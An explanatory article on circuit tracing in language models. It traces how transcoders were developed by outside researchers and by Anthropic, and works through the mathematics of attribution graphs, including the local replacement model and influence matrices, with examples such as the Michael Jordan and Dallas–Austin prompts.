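# Transcoders and circuit tracing: from outside researchers to Anthropic and back to open models

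## What circuit tracing tries to explain, and who built it

Circuit tracing is a method for finding out why a language model produced a particular word. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to describe a neural network's computations in terms people can understand. A trace produces a graph for a single prompt, connecting the words of the prompt to the model's output through the internal steps between them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the method in March 2025. University researchers had developed its central component, the transcoder, the year before, partly from ideas Anthropic had suggested. A free library now lets anyone run the method on a number of models with public weights.

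In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have memorised the whole sentence, or one part of the computation may have established that a sport comes next while another connected Jordan with basketball, and the model combined the two at the end.

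The trace was closer to the second account. One path started at the words "plays" and "sport" and raised the scores of sports in general, including football. Another started at the name and ran through units associated with basketball, which raised the score for "basketball" and lowered the score for "football". Ameisen and colleagues then switched off the units at the start of each path in the model itself. Either change had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a comparatively small effect on the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

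That summary simplifies the underlying units. The box the researchers labeled "Michael Jordan" contains units that respond to "Michael", units that respond to other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. A person judged that these units belonged together for this prompt.

### Layers, the residual stream, MLPs and attention

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or special characters. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token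 in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the layers add their outputs, the final score for a token such as "basketball" is a sum, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the vector. This makes tracing possible, since one can ask how much each earlier part of the model contributed to the score.

Most layers have two parts, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and attention. The MLP processes each token position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get the inputs to its neurons, often thousands of them, applies a nonlinear function to each input, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get its output. Attention moves information between positions. The MLPs at "of", the last token of the Jordan prompt, can't directly use the vector at "Jordan", so any information about the player has to reach "of" through attention.

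Attention does two separate things, and the difference matters for what a trace can explain. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, describe them as two circuits. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") settles which positions the model reads. For a position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ it computes a score from both vectors,

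$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j,$$

and the scores, after normalisation, become a set of weights $A_{ij}$, the attention pattern. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") settles what the model copies from those positions. It adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. With the weights held fixed, the copying is linear: double the vector at "Jordan" and whatever arrives from it at "of" doubles too. The choice of positions is not linear, since the score multiplies two vectors together.

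Circuit tracing takes the attention pattern as given and follows only the information copied through it. A graph therefore shows the information that travelled from "Jordan" to "of", but not why the model attended to "Jordan". This can hide a word's role. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how the same 18-layer model completes the acronym for a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect it mattered mainly by steering attention.

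### Why neurons are the wrong unit, and what a feature is

Reading an MLP neuron by neuron works poorly because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. This works as long as only a few concepts occur at once.

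If that is right, the natural units are patterns across neurons. A feature is a learned unit of this kind that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people recognise. It is uncertain whether features are the model's real building blocks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, left open whether they are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes the model's activations at one place and rebuilds them from a few active features. In the form that Ge and colleagues give, with $x$ for the original vector and $\hat{x}$ for the rebuilt one:

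$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The vector $f$ lists how active each feature is. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the rebuilt vector. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$, whose first term penalises a bad reconstruction and whose second penalises total feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. The list $f$ is much longer than $x$, often 32 times as long or more (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). Because there are many features and training favours using only a few at a time, a recurring pattern tends to get its own feature.

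The autoencoder is trained without labeled concepts, so its features come without names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature is most active, check which output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and write down what these seem to have in common. Hanna and colleagues show one feature that seems to be active at the ends of plural subjects, such as "The keys" in a sentence beginning "The keys on the cabinet". They point out that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate such labels.

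### The gap that sparse autoencoders leave

Suppose one autoencoder finds a "Michael Jordan" feature in the residual stream just before an MLP, and another finds a "basketball" feature in that MLP's output. If both are active on a prompt, did the first cause the second?

The route between them runs through neurons, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to a particular feature. For example, a neuron might stay at zero until its input passes 1 and then output the excess. If the "Michael Jordan" feature supplies 0.6 and a "sport" feature supplies another 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.2, though either feature alone would produce nothing. There is no general answer to how much of the 0.2 is due to the Jordan feature, because that depends on what else was active. A real feature spreads over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the same problem arises at each one. *Transcoders Find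 Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways the analysis can fail. The circuits can grow too large to handle, or the researcher may be unable to separate what the model did on a particular input from what it does in general.

Before transcoders, researchers could work around this by switching off each active feature and running the model again, but that takes a separate run for every feature, which is a lot of computation even for small models. They could also estimate the effects from gradients, which is quick but, according to Hanna and colleagues, gives lower-quality estimates. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network that imitates the MLP itself, so researchers can trace influence from feature to feature without going through the original neurons.

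### The steps of a trace

A trace has five steps. Researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, which they can reuse for later traces of the same model. They then compute an attribution graph for a specific prompt, whose edges give the direct effect of each token and feature on later features and on the output. The full graph is far too large to read, so they prune it to the parts that most influence the output. Next, they label the graph by hand, naming features and grouping those with the same role into supernodes such as "say a sport". Finally, they test the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

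The last step is needed because the graph describes the replacement model, and the original model may produce the same word through a different mechanism. For this reason, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) treat their graphs as hypotheses in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They say that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are the successes.

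### Who built it, and when

- January 2024: Anthropic's interpretability team described early experiments in which a sparse network predicts an MLP's output from its input.
- May 2024: Ge and colleagues, of the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai, published a way of finding circuits with transcoders and tried it on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model.
- June 2024: Dunefsky and colleagues published their transcoder paper, a project of Yale and Columbia researchers in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors.
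- October 2024: Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced Anthropic's crosscoders, sparse networks that span several layers, and mentioned first trials of a "cross-layer transcoder".
- 27 March 2025: Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, on the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.
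- 29 May 2025: Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library, written by two members of its Fellows programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski.
- Later in 2025: Researchers from five organisations published a joint report on replications and extensions, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce.
- 9 November 2025: Hanna and colleagues presented the library at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models.
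- February 2026: *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) took the method to a model that handles images as well as text.
- March 2026: Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released a library for training cross-layer transcoders.
- April 2026: *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, used circuit-tracer to study planning.
- May 2026: *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applied transcoder circuits to the memory of AI agents.
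- June 2026: *DifFRACT* (2026) carried circuit tracing over to diffusion models, which generate images.
- September 2026: *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) looked at facts whose answer depends on the date.

The five organisations behind the joint report had different connections to the method. Anthropic had introduced attribution graphs. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features and make graphs without writing code. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site features graphs of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B alongside Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained the transcoders for the Gemma graphs in a project named Gemma Scope. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open models and research tools, had written a separate graph library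 called Attribute. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had built an in-house version and used it to study how GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons.

The efforts at EleutherAI and Goodfire are probably better evidence than circuit-tracer of whether the method works outside Anthropic, because circuit-tracer is only partly an outside product. Hanna was at the University of Amsterdam, but wrote the library as an Anthropic Fellow. Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic were mentors on the project, and both co-wrote the library paper. Two of the same people wrote the planning study of April 2026. Draye and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, the University of Toronto and other institutions, are further removed from Anthropic. They wrote their own training code, in part because Anthropic does not release its own, but still use circuit-tracer to compute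 the graphs.

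## Replacing an MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder: an encoder, a ReLU and a decoder. But while an autoencoder placed on an MLP's output reconstructs that output, a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. It therefore has to reproduce the MLP's computation, not just describe the result.

Write $x$ for the vector entering the MLP and $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ for its output. The transcoder computes

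$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad T(x) = W_D f(x) + b_D$$

Each feature has two vectors of its own. Its encoder $e_i$, a row of $W_E$, determines what it responds to: the feature is active when the dot product of $e_i$ with $x$, plus a bias, is above zero. Its decoder $d_i$, a column of $W_D$, is what the feature writes to the stream, scaled by how active it is. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transcoder}} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - T(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

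A sparse autoencoder's loss has the same two terms, and an autoencoder on the MLP's output would be trained to reconstruct the same vector. But the autoencoder computes its features from that output, $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$, while the transcoder computes them from the MLP's input, $x$. A transcoder has the same form as an MLP, but it is much wider than the original and has far fewer units active at a time.

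Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published the forum post *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* on 30 April 2024, before their paper. It compares an autoencoder to a debugger that reads out a program's variables at chosen points, and a transcoder to a tool that replaces one of the program's subroutines with a readable version. The only drawback they had found that autoencoders don't share was that training a transcoder requires activations from both sides of the MLP.

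### Why a contribution becomes a product

Suppose a later layer has its own transcoder, and take one of its features, $j$. Its encoder $e_j$ reads the residual stream $x'$ at that layer, which is a sum of everything the earlier layers wrote. The earlier transcoder's part of the sum is $\sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$ plus a constant. Leave attention and normalisation aside for the moment. Since a dot product distributes over a sum, the input to feature $j$, before its own ReLU, is

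$$e_j \cdot x' + b_j = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + \text{terms from everything else}$$

The contribution of the earlier feature $i$ to the later feature $j$ is therefore

$$f_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

This is the central result of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Anthropic later used the same kind of product to compute the edges in its attribution graphs.

For example, suppose the earlier feature has decoder $(1, 0, 2)$ and the later one has encoder $(0.5, 3, 1)$. Their dot product is $0.5 + 0 + 2 = 2.5$, so the earlier feature contributes 5 to the later feature's input when its activation is 2, and 1 when its activation is 0.4. The encoder's largest entry, 3, has no effect because the decoder is 0 in that coordinate. Whether the later feature becomes active also depends on its bias and on contributions from elsewhere. With a bias of −2 and no other contributions,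 it would have activation 3 in the first case and be inactive in the second.

The 2.5 comes from the weights alone, so it is the same for every prompt, and only the activation changes. Before running any text, researchers can therefore list the earlier features that can drive a given later one, then check which of them did so on a particular input. This addresses the concern that a circuit found on one prompt might not separate what the model did there from what it does in general.

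Replacing an MLP with a transcoder keeps the nonlinearity but moves it inside the features, so everything between one feature and the next is linear. When two earlier features together push a later one past its threshold, there is still no unique way to divide the credit. Ge and colleagues point out that one could also get a linear account from the original neurons, by keeping the active ones for a given input and ignoring the rest, but people mostly can't interpret those neurons. The gain from a transcoder therefore depends on its features being readable and few.

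Fixed weights are also only a partial guide to what happens on real text. A feature with a large weight matters little if it is seldom active when the later feature is. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the features of an earlier transcoder by their fixed weight to one later feature, then by their average contribution to it over a dataset. For a layer-5 feature reading from layer 0 (layers are numbered from zero), the two top-ten lists shared six features. For a layer-8 feature reading from layer 2, the top-ten lists shared three features and the top-fifty lists shared only seven. Two cases are too few for a general estimate, but they show that someone who reads only the weights can pick the wrong causes.

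### Through attention and back to words

The formula so far covers a single token position. To follow information from one position to another, the researchers hold the attention pattern fixed, as described earlier, and use the linear copying that remains. If a head at position $t$ gives weight $A_{ts}$ to an earlier position $s$, then a feature $i$ at $s$ contributes

$$f_i \times A_{ts} \times (e_j^\top W_O W_V\, d_i)$$

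to feature $j$ at $t$. The bracket again depends only on the weights. One can read $W_V^\top W_O^\top e_j$ as an encoder for the head itself, the pattern it would have to pick up at $s$ in order to activate $j$ at $t$. The search then continues backwards from that pattern just as it would from an ordinary feature. Normalisation gets similar treatment: the researchers take its scaling factor on the given prompt as a constant.

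Even with sparse features, there are too many paths through the model to list, so Dunefsky and colleagues search greedily. They start from the feature they want to explain and keep the $k$ largest contributors among all earlier features and heads at all positions. They then find the $k$ largest contributors to each of these, which gives $k^2$ paths, and keep only the best $k$. They repeat this until the paths are long enough, then merge them into a graph by adding up the values of any node or edge that several paths share. Error nodes account for the transcoders' errors, the biases and the paths that the search dropped.

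This search takes little compute, but it permanently drops any path that looks weak at an early step, even if many such paths together would have mattered. The code accompanying the post includes an example, a feature for the word "caught", where the search missed part of the model's behaviour.

To interpret a layer-0 feature at the end of a path, the researchers de-embed it. They take the dot product of the feature's encoder with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and see which tokens score highest. For one layer-0 feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were pieces of surnames, especially Polish ones, such as "kowski" and "owicz". For a feature deeper in the model, they first find the layer-0 features with the largest fixed weights to it, then de-embed those. De-embedding uses no prompts, so the resulting description doesn't depend on passages someone picked out.

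### Explaining a feature without seeing its text

A person who has seen the passages that activate a feature can easily find a circuit that seems to explain them. To guard against this, Dunefsky and colleagues ran what they called blind case studies, without looking at the text of any prompt. They could look at fixed weights and de-embeddings, and at which features contributed on a prompt, as long as this didn't directly reveal the tokens. They looked at the passages only after writing down when they thought the feature was active.

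The example they describe in full is feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They chose it for its position in the list, as the 300th feature that was active often enough to count, so it wasn't picked for being easy. On one strongly activating input, the search led back to several positions:

- The token where the feature was active, number 37 in the prompt, contributed through two layer-0 features whose de-embeddings were semicolons.
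- Token 36 contributed through a feature whose top tokens were years such as 1973 and 1967.
- Token 35 contributed through a layer-6 feature that drew mainly on two layer-0 features for surnames, one of them the Polish-surname feature.
- Token 31 contributed through a feature for an opening parenthesis.

A parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggest an academic citation with another to follow, so the researchers guessed that the feature is active on semicolons inside such citations. A second input gave a similar result, with a small contribution from a feature for words like "Retrieved" and "Springer". When they looked at the passages where the feature was most active, they found that the guess was right but too narrow, because at lower strength the feature was also active on semicolons in other parenthetical phrases.

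*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports nine of these studies. Five succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. The forum post also mentions a failure, on a feature that turned out to respond to economic statistics. Nine cases in one small model don't give a reliable success rate. Still, a correct guess of this kind is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the researchers committed to a prediction that could have been wrong. The studies test whether the circuit explains when a feature is active, but not whether the feature does anything useful for the model's output.

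### How transcoders compared with autoencoders

Transcoders would be less useful if their features were harder to interpret than those of autoencoders. To compare the two, the researchers took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both trained on the same layer of Pythia-410M, an open model from EleutherAI. The two networks were about equally sparse, averaging 44 and 48 active features per token, respectively. The researchers mixed the features together and judged whether each had a recognisable pattern in the passages that activated it most strongly, without knowing which network it came from.

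| Judgement | Transcoder | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

A difference of three features in fifty could easily be chance, so the table supports the claim that the two methods' features are about equally interpretable, not that the transcoder's are more so. Among the interpretable features, sixteen of the autoencoder's seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder's. If that holds up, transcoders find more of the features that depend on context, which are more interesting to trace, but this sample is small too. Ratings based on top passages can also mislead, because a feature may look clean where it is most active and be less specific elsewhere, as the citation feature illustrates.

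Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoders and autoencoders on sparsity and accuracy. Letting more features be active can always make a substitute more accurate, so they trained both kinds of network with a range of values for the penalty $\lambda$, on models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. To measure accuracy, they replaced the MLP's output with the transcoder's or autoencoder's and measured the model's loss in predicting the next token. The transcoders did at least as well as the autoencoders at similar sparsity. The researchers had expected the transcoders to do worse, because they have to account for the MLP's computation as well as its output.

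The researchers didn't have the computing power to search thoroughly over training settings, and better settings might have put the autoencoders ahead. Even then, a slightly less accurate transcoder would be worth having for circuit tracing, since only the transcoder lets researchers trace circuits through the MLP.

A more serious limit is that the test replaces one layer at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues note that GPT-2 small isn't much worse when its layer-8 MLP always outputs its average value. A perfect substitute would therefore score only slightly better than a constant one, so even a mediocre transcoder will get a respectable score. They suspect that GPT-2 has this redundancy because OpenAI randomly switched off parts of the network during training.

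Replacing every MLP at once is a harder test, and closer to what a full trace requires. Loss here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The original model's loss was 3.59 nats, and it rose to 4.23 with transcoders in all 12 layers. It was 4.06 when the researchers kept the original first and last MLPs, which were the hardest to imitate. They considered this decent. But a rise of 0.64 means that the geometric mean of the probability on the correct token falls to about 53% of its original value, which is a large drop for a stand-in meant to explain the original model. A graph drawn from such a model needs to account for the errors.

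All these models are tiny by current standards. The researchers listed as an open question whether circuits in larger models would stay readable or become dense and messy.

### The greater-than circuit

The paper also examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where it tends to continue with a two-digit number above 37. Michael Hanna, who later co-wrote circuit-tracer, and two colleagues had analysed this behaviour in 2023 in terms of attention heads, MLPs and neurons, so there was an existing account to compare with.

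Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda focused on the MLP in layer 10. They looked at how its transcoder features respond to different starting years and which ending years those features promote. They then removed all but the most important features, measured how well the model still did the task, and repeated the test with the original neurons. When they kept only a handful of units, the features preserved more of the ability than the neurons did. This is consistent with the features being better units for describing the computation.

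One feature broke the pattern by lowering performance when it was included. GPT-2 may contain a component that pushes towards wrong years but is outweighed by others, in which case the transcoder has captured a real part of the model. Or the feature may be an error in the transcoder's approximation of the MLP. Because the experiment used the transcoder's version of layer 10, distinguishing between these explanations would require a test in the original model.

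### The parallel work at Fudan

Ge and colleagues posted their paper on 22 May 2024, three weeks after the forum post and almost four weeks before the Yale and Columbia paper. It calls the same network a "skip SAE", which is a different design from the later "skip transcoders". The paper cites neither the forum post nor Anthropic's January note, which, together with the separate name, suggests that they worked independently. By the time the paper appeared at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference that summer, they had adopted the word "transcoders".

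One group trained a skip SAE with 24,576 features for each of the 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small and compared them with ordinary autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs. The skip SAEs had better sparsity and reconstruction in 8 of the 12 layers. This agrees with the other group, which used separately written code and found that this approach did as well as ordinary autoencoders or slightly better.

They also independently reached the main theoretical point, which they call a linear computation graph. For a fixed prompt and attention pattern, once the inactive features are dropped, every remaining feature's activation is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The only approximation comes from the transcoders' own errors. The output's score therefore equals the sum of the contributions from the graph's starting points, even after some nodes are deleted. Researchers can use this to tell how much of the output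 a pruned graph accounts for without running the model again. Rerunning it can mislead, because a model sometimes compensates when researchers switch part of it off.

Ge and colleagues prune with Hierarchical Attribution rather than the greedy search. The usual method computes every node's contribution to the output in a single backward pass, then deletes the nodes below a threshold. But a node's score may be high because of a path through another node that is about to be deleted. Hierarchical Attribution therefore deletes weak nodes during the backward pass, so paths through them don't add to the scores of upstream nodes. On 20 prompts and 30 thresholds, this preserved more of the output score than the usual method did for graphs of the same size. However, Ge and colleagues delete all the error nodes at the start because nobody can interpret them. The resulting graphs are cleaner than the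 model's real computation and don't show how much is missing.

One example of this additivity is a feature that is active inside square brackets. In a string like "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature raises its activation and a closing-bracket feature lowers it, mostly through a single attention head. At the "3", after two brackets have opened and one has closed, the opening-bracket feature contributes 314% of the final activation, and negative contributions bring the total back down.

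A second example better shows why features are useful. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and does the same if the first two names swap places. Earlier work on attention heads had treated both cases as one mechanism, and Ge and colleagues found that they used broadly the same heads. But the features were completely different. The model used a feature for a name following "and" when "Mary" came second, and a feature for people or objects likely to be the main topic of a text when "Mary" came first. The researchers call their diagram of this non-rigorous, and it is based on two sentences.

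Ge and colleagues went further on attention than Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda. They broke down a head's score for a pair of positions into contributions from pairs of features, which let them explain why the head attended where it did. In "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", GPT-2 copies the "M" after the second "Web". The copying head finds the earlier "M" because a feature for "Web" at the current position matches a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier one. However, Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is specific to particular inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda contributed the split into a fixed weight and a changing activation, along with the de-embeddings and blind studies that build on it.

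### Who had the idea

Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller had tried training a sparse network from an MLP's input to its output by the end of 2023, before either group. They included it in a code repository for training autoencoders. Their announcement, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, lists it among the experimental features as "MLP stretchers" and credits the suggestion to Max Li. The idea was that features might be the neurons of a much larger model, so they tried to stretch the MLP into a wider one. The results "seemed decent", but they decided not to pursue it.

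Anthropic's note of January 2024, "Predicting Future Activations" by Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah, was more specific about how the network would be useful. It describes three variants that the team was already trying. The first maps the inputs of an MLP's neurons to their outputs. The second, the transcoder, maps the residual stream before the MLP to the MLP's final output. The third does something similar for attention. The team had found interpretable features with both MLP variants but couldn't say whether they were better or worse than an autoencoder's. They also saw the main advantage, which is that the weights on both sides connect directly to the residual stream and so to other layers. This would make circuit analysis much easier.

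*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes the idea as "proposed, but not explored" in these two places. That is fair to the published record, since neither had a systematic evaluation or a worked circuit, but it slightly understates the earlier work. Such networks had been trained in both cases, and Anthropic had stated in words the property that the product formula makes exact. The paper thanks Batson for the discussion that prompted the work.

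People outside Anthropic did the rest. Jacob Dunefsky, at Yale, worked out the mathematics, wrote the code and ran the case studies. Philippe Chlenski, at Columbia, trained the transcoders for GPT-2 small, which the group released for all 12 layers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, supervised the two through MATS, and Dunefsky and colleagues credit him with the initial idea of using transcoders to reverse-engineer features. Several people, including some at Anthropic, came up with the network at about the same time, but the two outside groups produced the first public method for tracing circuits with it and the first real evidence that it worked. Dunefsky and his co-authors heard the name "transcoder" in conversation at MATS and couldn't find out who coined it.

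## Computing and pruning an attribution graph

When Dunefsky and colleagues put transcoders in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the model became noticeably worse at predicting text. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in their 18-layer model with their largest set of transcoders, its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. A graph of such a model would often explain an answer that the original didn't give. Their method therefore corrects the substitute model for each prompt before tracing.

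They use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The steps below also work with per-layer transcoders or raw neurons.

### The local replacement model

To correct the substitute, the researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoders. At every layer and token position, they add an error vector, which is the MLP's recorded output minus the transcoders' reconstruction. If the MLP's output was $(3, 1)$ and the reconstruction was $(2.5, 1.2)$, the error is $(0.5, -0.2)$. Finally, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

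The result is the local replacement model. On this prompt, all its activations and output scores exactly match those of the original model. This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the transcoders are accurate. Even if a transcoder always output zero, the error vectors would make up the whole difference. Judging the transcoders requires knowing how much of the output comes from features and how much from errors, which two scores described below measure.

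The match also holds only for one prompt, since a different prompt would have different errors and attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

Freezing attention and normalisation leaves only one kind of nonlinearity, the activation threshold inside each feature. Anthropic's transcoders use the JumpReLU function, which outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

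### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- Output nodes are candidates for the next token. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen include enough of them to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to a maximum of ten.
- Feature nodes are active features at particular positions, so a feature that is active on two tokens gets two nodes.
- Embedding nodes are the tokens of the prompt.
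- Error nodes are the error vectors. They have edges going out but none coming in, because nothing in the graph explains them.

An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of this activation adds to the target's input. This is the product from the 2024 papers, an activation times a weight, but $w_{s \to t}$ now covers more routes. It adds up every linear path between the two nodes, including paths that pass through several attention heads in turn. It also adds up everything a cross-layer feature writes before the target reads the stream:

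$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J^{\,\ell}\, e_t$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and target, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder. The matrix $J^{\,\ell}$ maps the encoder back to where the source wrote, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

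For example, suppose a layer-3 feature has activation 2, and a layer-6 feature is at the same position. The dot products of the first feature's decoders for layers 3, 4 and 5 with the second feature's encoder are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Ignoring attention, the weight is their sum, 1, and the edge is the activation times the weight, 2. The decoders for layer 6 and later don't contribute, because the layer-6 feature reads the residual stream before they write to it.

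Computing this separately for every pair of nodes would be slow, so the researchers run one backward pass per target, using the same routine that computes gradients in training. They insert the target's encoder vector at its position and layer and send it back through the original model, blocking gradients at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation factors. The vector that arrives at each earlier point is $J^{\,\ell} e_t$. Its dot product with what a source wrote there gives the edge, so a single pass yields all the edges into that target.

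Blocking the MLP outputs makes the edges direct. If "Dallas" affects "say Austin" only through a "Texas" feature, the graph has an edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "Texas" to "say Austin", but none from "Dallas" to "say Austin". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, also describes the edges as direct influence between features, excluding effects through intermediate ones.

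For an output node, the pass starts from the vector that the model uses to score that token, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. The graph therefore shows why the token scored higher than average, which is more informative than its raw score.

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of active features. With about a hundred active features per token position, a 20-token prompt needs around 2,000 backward passes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly expand the features that look most influential so far, treating unexpanded ones as errors. Hanna and Ameisen stop after 7,500 features.

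### Why the incoming edges add up

As in the derivation for a single pair of transcoders, a feature's encoder takes a dot product with the sum of everything written earlier. The feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold, is therefore the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The error nodes contain everything the transcoders missed, so there is no remainder. Anthropic's encoder formula has no separate bias, but in a transcoder that has biases, they add a constant.

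A small example helps here. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, along with a shortcut that skips this step. The real graph is much larger, but a cut-down version with invented numbers could look like this:

| Target | Incoming edges | Sum |
|---|---|---|
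| "Texas" feature | token "Dallas" +6, error +2 | 8 |
| "say Austin" feature | "Texas" +5, token "capital" +4, error −1 | 8 |
| Output "Austin" | "say Austin" +8, "Texas" +2 | 10 |

The sums are exact for the local replacement model, but they don't determine how to divide credit when a feature needs two inputs to pass its threshold.

### From edges to influence

Edges give only direct effects, so measuring how much "Dallas" matters to the answer means adding up all the paths between them. The raw edge weights aren't suitable for this because features have different scales. Ameisen and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that they sum to 1. "Texas" gets 0.75 from "Dallas" and 0.25 from error. "Say Austin" gets 0.5 from "Texas", 0.4 from "capital" and 0.1 from error. The output gets 0.8 from "say Austin" and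 0.2 from "Texas".

Let $A$ now be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. $A$ holds all paths of one step, $A^2$ all paths of two steps, and so on, so the total influence between every pair of nodes is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because a feature can only influence later layers, so the graph has no loops. In the example, the row of $B$ for the output works out as follows:

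| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.8 | | | 0.8 |
| "Texas" | 0.2 | 0.4 | | 0.6 |
| "Dallas" | | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| "capital" | | 0.32 | | 0.32 |
| error | | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

"Texas" has a weak direct edge to the output, but its influence is three quarters that of "say Austin". When a graph has several output nodes, the researchers average those nodes' rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

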